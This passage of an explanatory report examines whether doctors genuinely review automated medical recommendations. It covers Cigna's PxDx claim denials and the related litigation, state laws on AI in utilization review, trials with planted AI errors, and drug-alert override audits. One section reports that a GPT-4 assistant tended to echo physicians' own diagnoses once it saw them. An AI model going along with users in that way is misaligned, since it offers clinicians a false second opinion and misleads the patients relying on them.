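According to the documents that ProPublica saw, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 requests for payment through PxDx in two months of 2022, and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. In total,

300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours.

One doctor working full time could put in a hundred hours in two and a half weeks.

The average of 1.2 seconds per claim limits how many claims Cigna's doctors could have studied, even if they spent all their time on the difficult ones and none on the rest. The share that received at least *t* seconds could not exceed 1.2/*t*. At most 2% of the denials, or about 6,000, could have received a full minute, and at most 12% could have received ten seconds.

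Even without the 1.2-second figure, the number of denials shows how little time a medical director could have spent on each claim. Cigna sent its directors monthly scorecards of the PxDx cases they had handled. One director, Cheryl Dopke, who signed van Terheyden's letter, denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. If she had spent eight hours every weekday on these claims alone, she would have had just under ten seconds for each, and even working around the clock she would have had less than a minute.

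None of this required anyone to watch a doctor's screen or time her keystrokes. The scorecards named individuals, but the hundred-hour calculation needs only the number of denials and the average time spent on each. A hospital could make a similar calculation for a whole department from its own records, although a hospital doctor's time is harder to interpret, as a later section on drug alerts explains.

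### Cigna's reply

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them. In a press release, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as software that was neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm. Cigna added in its fact sheet that it used the process for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, paid 94% of the claims automatically, and had medical directors review the ones whose codes did not match. According to Cigna, the reviews took place after treatment, so they kept nobody from getting care, and a doctor could resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code.

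Some of this is a fair defence. A wrong denial of a $350 bill is much less serious than a wrong antibiotic. If a claim lacks the right code, a doctor's opinion may add little, and Cigna points out that Medicare also rejects some claims administratively when the codes don't match. (ProPublica reports that Medicare's automatic system does not reject payment on medical grounds.)

If the 94% figure held in those two months, 300,000 denials would mean that about five million claims went through PxDx, and that the software approved most of them without a doctor. The criticism, however, concerns the remaining 6%, which a doctor was supposed to judge, so the 94% figure does not rebut it. The fact sheet does not give a different review time for those claims.

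Whether PxDx counts as an algorithm also matters little. Cigna might have argued that doctors exercised their judgement when they drew up the list, and that signing merely applied it. That would be an honest description of a rule-based system, but it differs from telling patients that a medical director reviewed their claims.

### The lawsuits

The timing figures led to official inquiries. ProPublica later reported that Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers had written to Cigna. She cited how often Cigna reversed its refusals of prior authorisation, a different kind of denial, and suggested that PxDx might be making policyholders pay for care that their insurance should cover. Medical Economics reported that state regulators were also investigating and that members in California and Connecticut had brought separate class actions.

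The most useful ruling so far came on 31 March 2025, when the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California allowed part of the California case to continue (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). Cigna's plans promised that a medical director would determine medical necessity. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used PxDx to issue the denials. The court held that the plans' wording does not allow an algorithm to make the decision merely because a medical director "pushes the button".

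The court also considered a California statute that allows only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional to deny a request on grounds of medical necessity. It reasoned that doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request could not even oversee the algorithm. That average was therefore enough to support a claim that the required review had not taken place, without evidence of what any particular doctor did.

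The court did not find that the 1.2-second figure was accurate, because at this stage it must assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied the paragraph containing the figure but admitted that it had used PxDx to help determine medical necessity.

Three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, could not pursue the claims about PxDx. A Cigna medical officer stated that a PxDx denial always generates a particular letter and that the company had no such letters for these three, who had no evidence to the contrary. Aggregate figures can show a problem with a process, but an individual patient still needs a record showing that the process handled her case.

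The litigation is ongoing. The parties reported in their August 2026 *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs to ask the court to let the case proceed as a class action, with the last brief on that question due in March 2027. The existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027. Both sides are sharing depositions with the Connecticut case, *Snyder*, which also concerns PxDx. The depositions may establish how Cigna measured the 1.2 seconds.

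### What review time can and cannot prove

The time a doctor spends on a patient's file is better evidence than the acceptance rates discussed in the first section, but it can only rule out reading, not prove that the doctor read or thought about anything. Nobody can read a file in 1.2 seconds, but a long time may only mean that the doctor opened the file and answered the telephone.

A short review time can be misleading if it is measured from when the doctor opens a batch to when she signs it, because that leaves out anything she read beforehand. This is a bigger problem in hospitals than at insurers. A doctor who has just examined a patient and decided on an antibiotic may need only two seconds to see that the software agrees. A medical director at an insurer has not met the patient, so any review of the patient's circumstances must start with the file.

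Total review time is more useful as a warning sign that shows auditors where to look than as a target. A large insurer could afford to require a minimum time, since one minute for each of the 300,000 denials would take 5,000 hours, or about 15 doctors working full time for those two months. But the rule would be easy to satisfy without reviewing anything. Software could disable the "deny" button for sixty seconds while the doctor did something else, and the resulting records would look better than Cigna's. A minimum would also waste time on easy cases.

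### What California requires

California passed SB 1120 in 2024, and it took effect in January 2025. The state Senate had approved it 37 to 0, according to *SB 1120 (Becker)* (2024), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee warned in the analysis that AI can hide human bias behind apparent mathematical neutrality.

The earlier law already reserved denials for licensed professionals. SB 1120 adds that the software itself may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, and describes what the professional has to do. As the text in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024) puts it, the professional must decide "by reviewing and considering" three things:

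- the recommendation of the provider who requested the treatment;
- the patient's medical history, as applicable;
- the patient's individual clinical circumstances.

These state laws directly require a clinician to review the case, which neither Criterion 4 nor the FDA's sepsis order does. Unlike the FDA, a state can regulate both the insurer and the doctor.

The act would also have made Cigna's main distinction irrelevant, because it covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" and applies to reviews after treatment as well as before. An insurer might still argue that refusing to pay for a finished blood test doesn't deny "health care services", but that argument looks weak because the act expressly includes retrospective reviews.

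Two agencies enforce the rules. The Department of Managed Health Care supervises health plans and can impose an administrative penalty for each failure. It must also examine compliance during its periodic on-site surveys and discuss the results in its reports. A wilful violation by a health plan is a crime (California Legislature, 2025). The California Department of Insurance oversees other health insurers under a parallel provision, which it explained in *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025).

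The act requires a health plan to file its review procedures with the regulator, including disclosures about how it uses and oversees the software. The plan must periodically review the software's performance, use and outcomes, and keep the software open to inspection. When it denies a request, it must explain the clinical reasons in writing and give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. The telephone number may be the best of these safeguards, because a doctor in van Terheyden's position could call the medical director, ask what in the file had led to the denial, and soon find out whether the director had read it.

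Yet the act does not require a record of whether the professional opened the patient's file or how long she spent on it. A plan could meet every documentation rule with letters that software wrote and a doctor signed in bulk. The duty to review would still apply, but an inspector would have to prove the breach in other ways, and could sensibly start with the number of denials per doctor.

SB 1120 also does not cover everyone. Federal law on employee benefits overrides many state rules for plans that employers fund themselves, even if an insurer such as Cigna administers them. For members of those plans, the promise in the plan document may be the better protection, as it was at this stage of the Cigna case.

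### Texas and other states

Texas SB 1188, in force since September 2025, applies to clinicians who treat patients. They may use AI to help with a diagnosis, or to recommend a diagnosis or treatment based on the patient's record, if they act within the scope of their licence, no other law prohibits that use, and they review all records created with AI in a way that meets the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. They must also disclose their use of AI to patients. The state attorney general can sue for civil penalties of $5,000 to $250,000 per violation.

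The review condition covers records that the AI created, not the basis for its recommendations. If AI drafts a note recommending an antibiotic, the doctor must review the note, but she could do that by checking that it is complete and describes the visit correctly, without asking why the software chose that drug. If the software only displays the name of a drug and she types the order herself, there is arguably no AI-created record to review. The disclosure to patients will leave some evidence that she used AI, but it won't show whether she checked the output.

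A second Texas law, SB 815, bars the companies that review claims for insurers from using an automated system to make any part of a decision against the patient, and lets the state insurance commissioner inspect their systems at any time. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually and exercise independent medical judgement, without relying solely on recommendations from another source. Signing fifty denials in ten seconds would be very hard to reconcile with the requirement to review each one individually. In psychotherapy, a 2025 Illinois law forbids licensed professionals to let AI produce treatment plans that they have not reviewed and approved. The state's professional regulator can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

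| Law | Who must review | What they must review |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Insurer's licensed reviewer | The provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances |
| Texas SB 1188 | Treating practitioner | Records created with AI |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Insurer's medical director | Each medical-necessity denial |
| Illinois psychotherapy law | Licensed therapist | Treatment plans and recommendations generated by AI |

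These state laws require the clinician to actually do the review, which weakens the claim that regulators require only the opportunity for it. That claim was about device regulators, however, and none of these agencies is one. The laws contain much less about proving that a review took place. No published penalty under any of them appears to have been based on a reviewer's failure to look, which is perhaps unsurprising for such recent laws.

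### What boards and courts expect of the treating doctor

Most doctors who use decision-support software outside these states, or for purposes these laws do not cover, are bound only by the general rules of their profession. The Federation of State Medical Boards' 2024 position, described in the first section, holds doctors responsible whether or not they follow the software. A board can discipline a doctor for careless prescribing without a special AI law.

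A patient suing for malpractice generally has to prove that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused an injury. If the patient in the first section's penicillin example has a severe reaction, the doctor who signed can't defend herself just by pointing to the software, because checking for allergies is part of ordinary care. The patient may also have a claim against the hospital or the manufacturer, but that does not excuse the doctor.

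Rejecting the software's advice is also risky. If the software correctly recommends a drug and the doctor chooses another that fails, the patient's lawyer can present the recommendation as a warning the doctor ignored. The doctor might have had an excellent reason, such as a recent test result that the software lacked, and a sentence in the chart would help prove it. Fear of lawsuits therefore reinforces the imbalance in the Federation's guidance, which asks doctors to document disagreement with the software but not agreement.

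Malpractice law also does nothing about a doctor who never checks the software if the wrong recommendations she accepts happen to cause no lasting injury, because no patient then has a claim worth bringing. When a wrong recommendation does cause harm, the patient's lawyer may obtain the hospital's audit log and find that the doctor signed two seconds after the recommendation appeared. That would be damaging, but if she replied that she had already chosen the same drug, the log might not disprove it.

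## Experiments in which the software was deliberately wrong

The laws and guidance covered so far mostly assume that a clinician who can see the basis for a recommendation will notice when it is wrong. Researchers can rarely test this assumption with hospital records, because they may never find out which recommendations were wrong. In an experiment, they can insert known errors and count how many the clinicians accept.

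### Wrong diagnoses from ChatGPT

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. For each case, the physicians could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual references. A randomly chosen half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically.

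Three doctors scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps, without knowing which advice each physician had received. The physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

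These averages appear to cover all six cases, although the advice contained errors in only three. If the errors did not lower scores on the other three, the loss on the cases with wrong advice was about twice the average, or 28 points. Only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger still.

The 14-point difference is harder to interpret because the trial had no group that worked without AI. For example, if a doctor would score 78% alone, 85% with good advice and 73% with flawed advice, the errors account for only five of the 12 points between the last two scores. The other seven come from not receiving good advice. Other evidence suggests that wrong advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study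 of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations made participants significantly less accurate than they were unaided.

Half the advice in the flawed set was wrong, a far higher error rate than anyone would tolerate from a product in use. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o, but that matters little because the researchers planted the errors.

### Doctors who chose a dose first

Doctors did much better in a prescribing experiment at Imperial College London. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 intensive care doctors in a mock ward with a mannequin, a paper chart, a monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six simulated patients with sepsis and chose hourly doses of fluids and of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed a recommended dose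 with four kinds of explanation. The researchers had invented all the recommendations. Each doctor saw four that were safe and two that were dangerously high or low.

The researchers asked the physicians whether they would stop each recommendation if a machine were about to administer it automatically. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. (The abstract's figure of 92% for the unsafe ones also counts cases in which the physician only asked for a senior opinion.) In the notation of the first section, *w*, the share of wrong recommendations accepted, was about 17%, and *u*, the share of right ones rejected, was 29%.

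Several features of the experiment made the errors easier to catch. The unsafe doses were extreme, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the results could therefore overstate how often doctors would stop a bad dose. The physicians had no time pressure, and they knew that nobody had tested the tool prospectively on patients. They had also committed to a dose before seeing the software's recommendation. That may have helped a great deal, but the experiment had no comparison group that saw the recommendation first.

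Rejecting a recommendation doesn't fully protect a doctor from its influence. The researchers also measured how far each physician's own dose moved towards the software's:

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose).

An influence score of 0 means that the physician ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it. Influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. Suppose a doctor first chooses 10 units and her influence score is 0.2. A recommendation of 12 units moves her dose to 10.4, but a recommendation of 30 moves it to 14. She could refuse to let a machine give 30 units and still prescribe more than she first chose. The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that influence was equal, but it is a reason to look at the final prescription as well as the veto.

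### Where the doctors looked

The physicians also wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for 19 of the 38. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) report that the physicians looked at the AI screen more when the recommendation was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations against 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the additional fixations were on the recommendation. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, but the study was too small to distinguish this difference from chance. Festor and colleagues report that the physicians did not go back to the chart and the monitor more often after an unsafe recommendation.

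Most likely, the physicians recognised a bad dose by comparing it with what they already knew and had chosen, without investigating the software's reasons. That is still independent judgement, and it worked fairly well here, but it depends on the doctor being able to reach a sensible answer alone. It would help much less when the software recommends something the doctor would not have considered, which is when showing the basis for a recommendation is supposed to help most.

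The physicians nevertheless rated the explanations highly, at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. Their ratings of the different kinds of explanation did not correlate with how much they looked at each. A survey in which users call a software maker's explanations helpful is therefore weak evidence that anyone relies on them to catch errors.

### How often doctors follow wrong advice

In pathology, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports automation bias of about 7%, counting errors that would have been unlikely without the AI's input. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, although there may have been too few to detect a change. It did increase agreement with wrong AI output, so the errors may have become more serious.

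The 7% in pathology, the 17% in intensive care and the 14-point loss in the ChatGPT trial measure different things, so averaging them would not give a general rate at which doctors accept bad advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. For a regulator, a result for one product is therefore poor evidence about another, even if a qualified doctor has the same role in both.

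Wrong advice from a person can be just as damaging. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice made clinicians significantly less accurate regardless of the label. Removing the software would therefore not remove the problem if doctors turned to colleagues instead, although a software error can affect hundreds of hospitals at once and a colleague's mistake does not.

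### Two earlier studies of medical images

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports some of the largest effects. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category, the standard grading that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for every mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

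| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Incorrect suggestions misled them less than their less experienced colleagues, but they still got most of those cases wrong. The radiologists could display a heatmap of the AI's supposed evaluation. Average reading time fell as the experiment went on, which might reflect growing trust or just practice.

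The review *Augmentation or erosion* warns against applying these figures directly to practice, because the system was simulated. The initial run of ten correct suggestions may also have affected the results, since early experience with a system strongly shapes how people use it later. Like the ChatGPT trial, the experiment compared bad advice with good advice rather than with unaided reading, so the drop includes the loss of the help that correct suggestions gave.

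Later experiments found the effect in general diagnosis and prescribing as well as in reading images. They also showed that it can be much smaller when doctors form their own view first or when the software's error is obviously dangerous, but they have not shown that it disappears.

The second earlier study is directly relevant to Criterion 4, which requires the maker to intend that the doctor can review the basis for a recommendation. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) randomised 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's respiratory failure. They saw two cases without AI, three with a standard model and three with a systematically biased one. Half also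 saw explanations of the model's output.

The researchers built in biases that a doctor could recognise in principle. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith give the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The explanation was a heatmap on the chest X-ray showing which areas had influenced the model. For that model, the heatmap highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, which are irrelevant to pneumonia.

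Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 points without explanations and 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them. Explanations therefore reduced the loss by about 2.3 points, or a fifth, but this difference was not statistically significant. Its confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so a useful effect is possible, but explanations are very unlikely to offset the whole loss.

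### Does this refute Criterion 4?

The result counts against the assumption behind the criterion, but the software tested would not be exempt, because software that analyses X-rays fails Criterion 1 and remains a device regardless of how its output is explained. A heatmap is also a much poorer explanation than the FDA's guidance describes. It shows which parts of the image influenced the model but leaves the doctor to work out why. She might see a highlighted shoulder bone and not realise that the software was in effect using the patient's age. A sentence stating that the model gives great weight to age, or a validation table showing poor results in patients over 80, might have helped her more.

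There is little evidence that explanations help doctors reject wrong advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding explanations raised it by less than one more percentage point, which was not significant. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and occasionally make people trust wrong recommendations more.

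An explanation may still be worth requiring because it can help a pharmacist investigate a bad outcome or a hospital decide whether to buy the product. But the evidence doesn't justify treating an on-screen explanation as a safeguard in itself. To find out whether a product's explanation helps doctors catch errors, the FDA would have to ask the maker to test that.

### Judging before seeing the advice

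A doctor who writes down her own answer first can't mistake the software's answer for her own, but this takes more time and may have another drawback. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 70 US physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group answered before seeing the AI's analysis, and the other saw the analysis from the start.

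The physicians who answered first scored 75% before they saw the AI's analysis and 82% afterwards. Those who saw the analysis first scored 85%. The three-point difference between the final scores was not significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the physicians who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher, a significant difference.

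Physicians took an average of 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 seconds when the AI answered first. The 57-second difference (about 9%) was not statistically significant. When the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the difference rose to 92 seconds (about 15%) and was statistically significant.

The researchers planted no errors, and the AI scored 87% by itself, so physicians who followed it early usually gained. The seemingly poor result for judging first therefore reflects its disadvantage when the advice is good. The trial could show the benefit of resisting bad advice only in the few cases where the AI happened to be misleading. After seeing the AI's analysis, physicians who had answered first improved their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and worsened them in 8%.

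Judging first also makes review easier to verify, because it creates a record of the doctor's initial decision, which an ordinary chart lacks. In the malpractice example at the end of the previous section, a doctor who signed two seconds after the recommendation appeared could use that record to prove that she had already chosen the same drug.

Asking doctors to judge first can bias the AI if it sees their answers. In the trial, the physicians pasted their answers into the chatbot, and the AI tended to agree with them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them, but only 3% of the time when it went first. Telling the model to disregard the physician's answers did not always work. Software that asks doctors to judge first should therefore store their answers and withhold them from the model until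 it has produced its own. Otherwise, doctors may mistake a repetition of their own views for a second opinion.

Requiring a full written diagnosis for every prescription would also be too demanding. A doctor could choose an antibiotic from a menu in a few seconds before the software revealed its choice, but the trial's timings are weak evidence of how long this would take on a ward or whether it would prevent errors.

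### Showing uncertainty, forcing a check and training

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports the clearest gain among experiments with planted errors. In this trial, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which were deliberately wrong in three of the cases. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and each recommendation came with an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light, based on the average from three language models of different families. This second group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The abstract doesn't report whether they took longer.

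This gain is about half the size of the loss that Qazi and colleagues measured, but the comparison is rough because the two trials used different models and participants. It is also unclear how the physicians used the light. Some may have examined the case more carefully when it was red, while others may have just switched their trust from one piece of software to another. Both responses would raise the score, but only the careful physicians would still catch an error that got a green light.

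Planted errors might also make this method look more effective than it is. If a researcher changes ChatGPT's correct diagnosis to a wrong one, three other models have a good chance of spotting the error. But when a model makes a mistake on its own, for example because a patient's symptoms are misleading, the others may well make the same mistake. The method needs testing on errors that models actually make.

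Software can also handle uncertainty by withholding its less certain predictions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, in which clinicians miss a condition that the patient has. Clinicians may take the absence of a prediction as a sign that nothing is wrong, which is the error of omission described in the first section.

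Prompts that force a check have less evidence behind them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses slow, deliberate thinking as one possible remedy. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the physicians who answered first had to revise or keep their answers after reading the AI's analysis. This was a kind of forced check, but the trial did not measure its separate effect. A hospital that added a mandatory "Have you considered alternatives?" screen would be guessing about its benefit, and doctors might soon click through it without thinking.

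Training alone is not enough, since 20 hours of it did not prevent the losses in Pakistan. It may have reduced them, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), which describes a pilot exercise for second-year medical students that combined a chatbot with a lecture on AI, notes that there has been little empirical evaluation of automation bias at that stage of training.

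### Is vigilance a weak safeguard?

*The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, 2024) argues that human vigilance is too unreliable to make AI safe, and suggests designs that would support that vigilance. The argument becomes stronger as software improves. According to the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), if a model rarely errs, clinicians may become less vigilant over time and miss the few errors it makes. A doctor who sees wrong advice once in two hundred cases learns that checking almost never finds an error, and so has less reason to stay alert than one who sees it in every second case.

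Incentives can weaken review too. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) describes a specialist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, while the AI flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the AI's output could lead to unnecessary care. Overriding it means writing a justification, reassuring the patient and risking a lawsuit if the AI was right. Even a doctor who has spotted the error may therefore order the biopsy. Toro-Tobon and colleagues conclude that the "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors who are already short of time and attention.

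Defenders of clinician review can argue that written cases understate the care doctors take with real patients, since misdiagnosing a vignette harms nobody. On a ward, a doctor can also examine the patient again, wait for the next blood test or ask a colleague. Physicians in the mock intensive care ward could do a little of this, and they stopped most of the unsafe doses. Junior physicians there also asked for a second opinion far more often than senior ones, which a written test might not have captured.

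*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics. Researchers tested whether a classifier could distinguish the notes of physicians who had received a chatbot's assessment from the notes of those who had not. The classifier did little better than guessing, which the paper calls compelling evidence that the physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's content.

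That conclusion is too strong. If the chatbot's assessment usually matched what the physicians would have written anyway, they could have copied it without leaving a detectable difference. The researchers also planted no errors, so the result doesn't show that physicians would have rejected a wrong assessment. It is mildly reassuring about wholesale copying but provides little evidence about whether physicians reviewed the assessments.

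Vignettes could just as easily overstate care. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, knew that their answers would be scored, and had no other patients waiting, conditions that many doctors lack. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence comes from static text cases or structured tasks, and it also found a signal of overreliance in its own simulated live consultations.

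On current evidence, the vigilance argument is the more persuasive of the two, at least against relying on review alone. Reviewers accepted some planted errors in every setting, including the one with attentive specialists and extreme doses. But the combination of doctor and software can still be safe when review is weak. In the example from the section on sepsis alerts, the more careful reviewer let wrong advice through in 1% of cases. If a better version of the software errs in only 1% of cases, and its doctors grow complacent and accept 60% of those errors, wrong advice gets through in 0.6% of cases. Patients are then safer even though review has become much worse. In that case the regulator should attribute the improvement to the software and require evidence of its accuracy, which Criterion 4 does not do.

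### What evidence would decide between them

A hospital could compare how the same doctors perform on written cases and in ordinary work. It could measure ordinary work with the sample review suggested in the section on sepsis alerts, as long as the independent reviewers did not know what the treating doctors had done. If doctors accepted 40% of wrong recommendations in written cases but only 10% on the ward, the defenders of review would be right that written cases overstate how often doctors accept errors. The errors would have to be about equally hard to spot in both settings, because otherwise the comparison would mostly reflect how obvious the errors were.

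Researchers also need to vary how often the software errs because, if the vigilance argument is right, doctors will accept a larger share of its errors as errors become rarer. Testing low error rates requires many more cases. Collecting 100 wrong recommendations takes 200 cases if half are wrong, but 5,000 if one in fifty is. A trial the size of the one in Pakistan, with 44 doctors and six cases each, would contain only about five errors at the lower rate. Experimenters probably plant so many errors to keep the number of cases manageable.

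For Criterion 4, the most useful trial would repeat the design of Jabbour and colleagues, but with the kind of explanation the FDA recommends. Two groups of doctors would see the same treatment recommendations, some of them wrong. One group would see only the recommendations, and the other would also see the guideline match, the missing data and the validation results. The trial would measure how many wrong recommendations each group accepted, how many right ones it rejected and how long its decisions took. A manufacturer could run a small version before launch with a few dozen doctors and its own product.

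## Drug alerts: what override audits and record logs show

Outside an experiment, a hospital has to work out afterwards which recommendations were wrong. Hospitals have the most practice at this with drug alerts, the warnings about interactions, allergies, doses and duplicate prescriptions that appear when a doctor enters an order. Doctors override many of these alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) reports that override rates can exceed 90% and that repeated false alarms can make overriding a habit. Researchers have audited these overrides for more than a decade.

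### How an override audit works

Suppose a doctor prescribes spironolactone to a patient with heart failure who already takes ramipril. Both drugs can raise blood potassium, and high potassium can disturb the heartbeat, so an alert appears. The doctor overrides it and picks "will monitor" from a menu of reasons. Doctors often combine these drugs in heart failure, and the override is reasonable if someone keeps checking the patient's potassium.

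An auditor draws a sample from the hospital's list of overridden alerts. A pharmacist or physician compares each override with the patient's chart, using criteria that the auditors set in advance. For this alert, the criteria might accept an override if the patient's potassium and kidney function were normal and the doctor ordered another potassium test within two weeks. The auditor can therefore check in the chart whether the doctor did what they committed to do when they chose the override reason.

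A second reviewer should judge the same cases independently, because the verdict may depend on who gives it. Simple agreement makes reviewers look more consistent than they are, since two people who call most overrides appropriate will often agree by chance. Auditors commonly correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two reviewers each call 80% of overrides appropriate, they would agree in 68% of cases by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree in 80% of cases, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

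The choice of which overrides to review can affect the results as much as how they are judged. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 drug-interaction alerts from 2009 to 2011 in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Prescribers accepted 40% of them. The researchers picked the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, drew eight overrides at random from each, and judged 68.2% of these 496 overrides appropriate. Many of the others put patients at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure or of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction. It is worrying that nearly a third were inappropriate, because the hospitals had already screened the alerts to minimise unimportant warnings. But this figure comes from the prescribers who overrode alerts most often and can't be applied to everyone else.

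### The two Nanji audits

Karen Nanji led two of the best-known audits. The first, *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014), covered 157,483 alerts over three years. Prescribers overrode 52.6% of them, and reviewers classified about 53% of the overrides as appropriate. The second, *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2018), was set in a large teaching hospital, where prescribers overrode 73.3% of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts. About 60% of the overrides were appropriate.

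The averages combine types of alert with very different results. In the hospital, the reviewers judged appropriate 98% of the overrides of duplicate-drug alerts and 96.5% of those for allergies, but only 2.2% of the overrides of alerts that suggested a different drug because of the patient's kidney function. Switching off the duplicate-drug alerts would therefore have lowered the hospital's average share of appropriate overrides, even if doctors' behavior had not changed.

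Audits of the same kind of alert can also reach different verdicts. In the outpatient study, reviewers judged 12% of the overrides of kidney-related alerts appropriate. Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, judged 29.4% of a sample of 289 appropriate, even though the two studies had an author in common, Nanji. Prescribers overrode about 78% of these alerts in both studies. Differences in the samples or the criteria could explain the gap. Both results suggest that prescribers were ignoring good advice about kidneys, but a regulator who set a minimum share of appropriate overrides would also have to specify how auditors should judge them.

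### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Some recent studies audit the alerts themselves, which is necessary because overriding a bad alert is the right response. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (2025), two experienced pharmacists checked 647 alerts, nearly all rated highly severe, and found the content of 82.7% appropriate. The rest included 28 potassium warnings about products that contain very little potassium, such as a common laxative. The pharmacists followed the "four-eyes principle", which requires two people to examine each case. This is a sensible way to reach a shared verdict, but it doesn't show how often they would have disagreed if they had worked separately.

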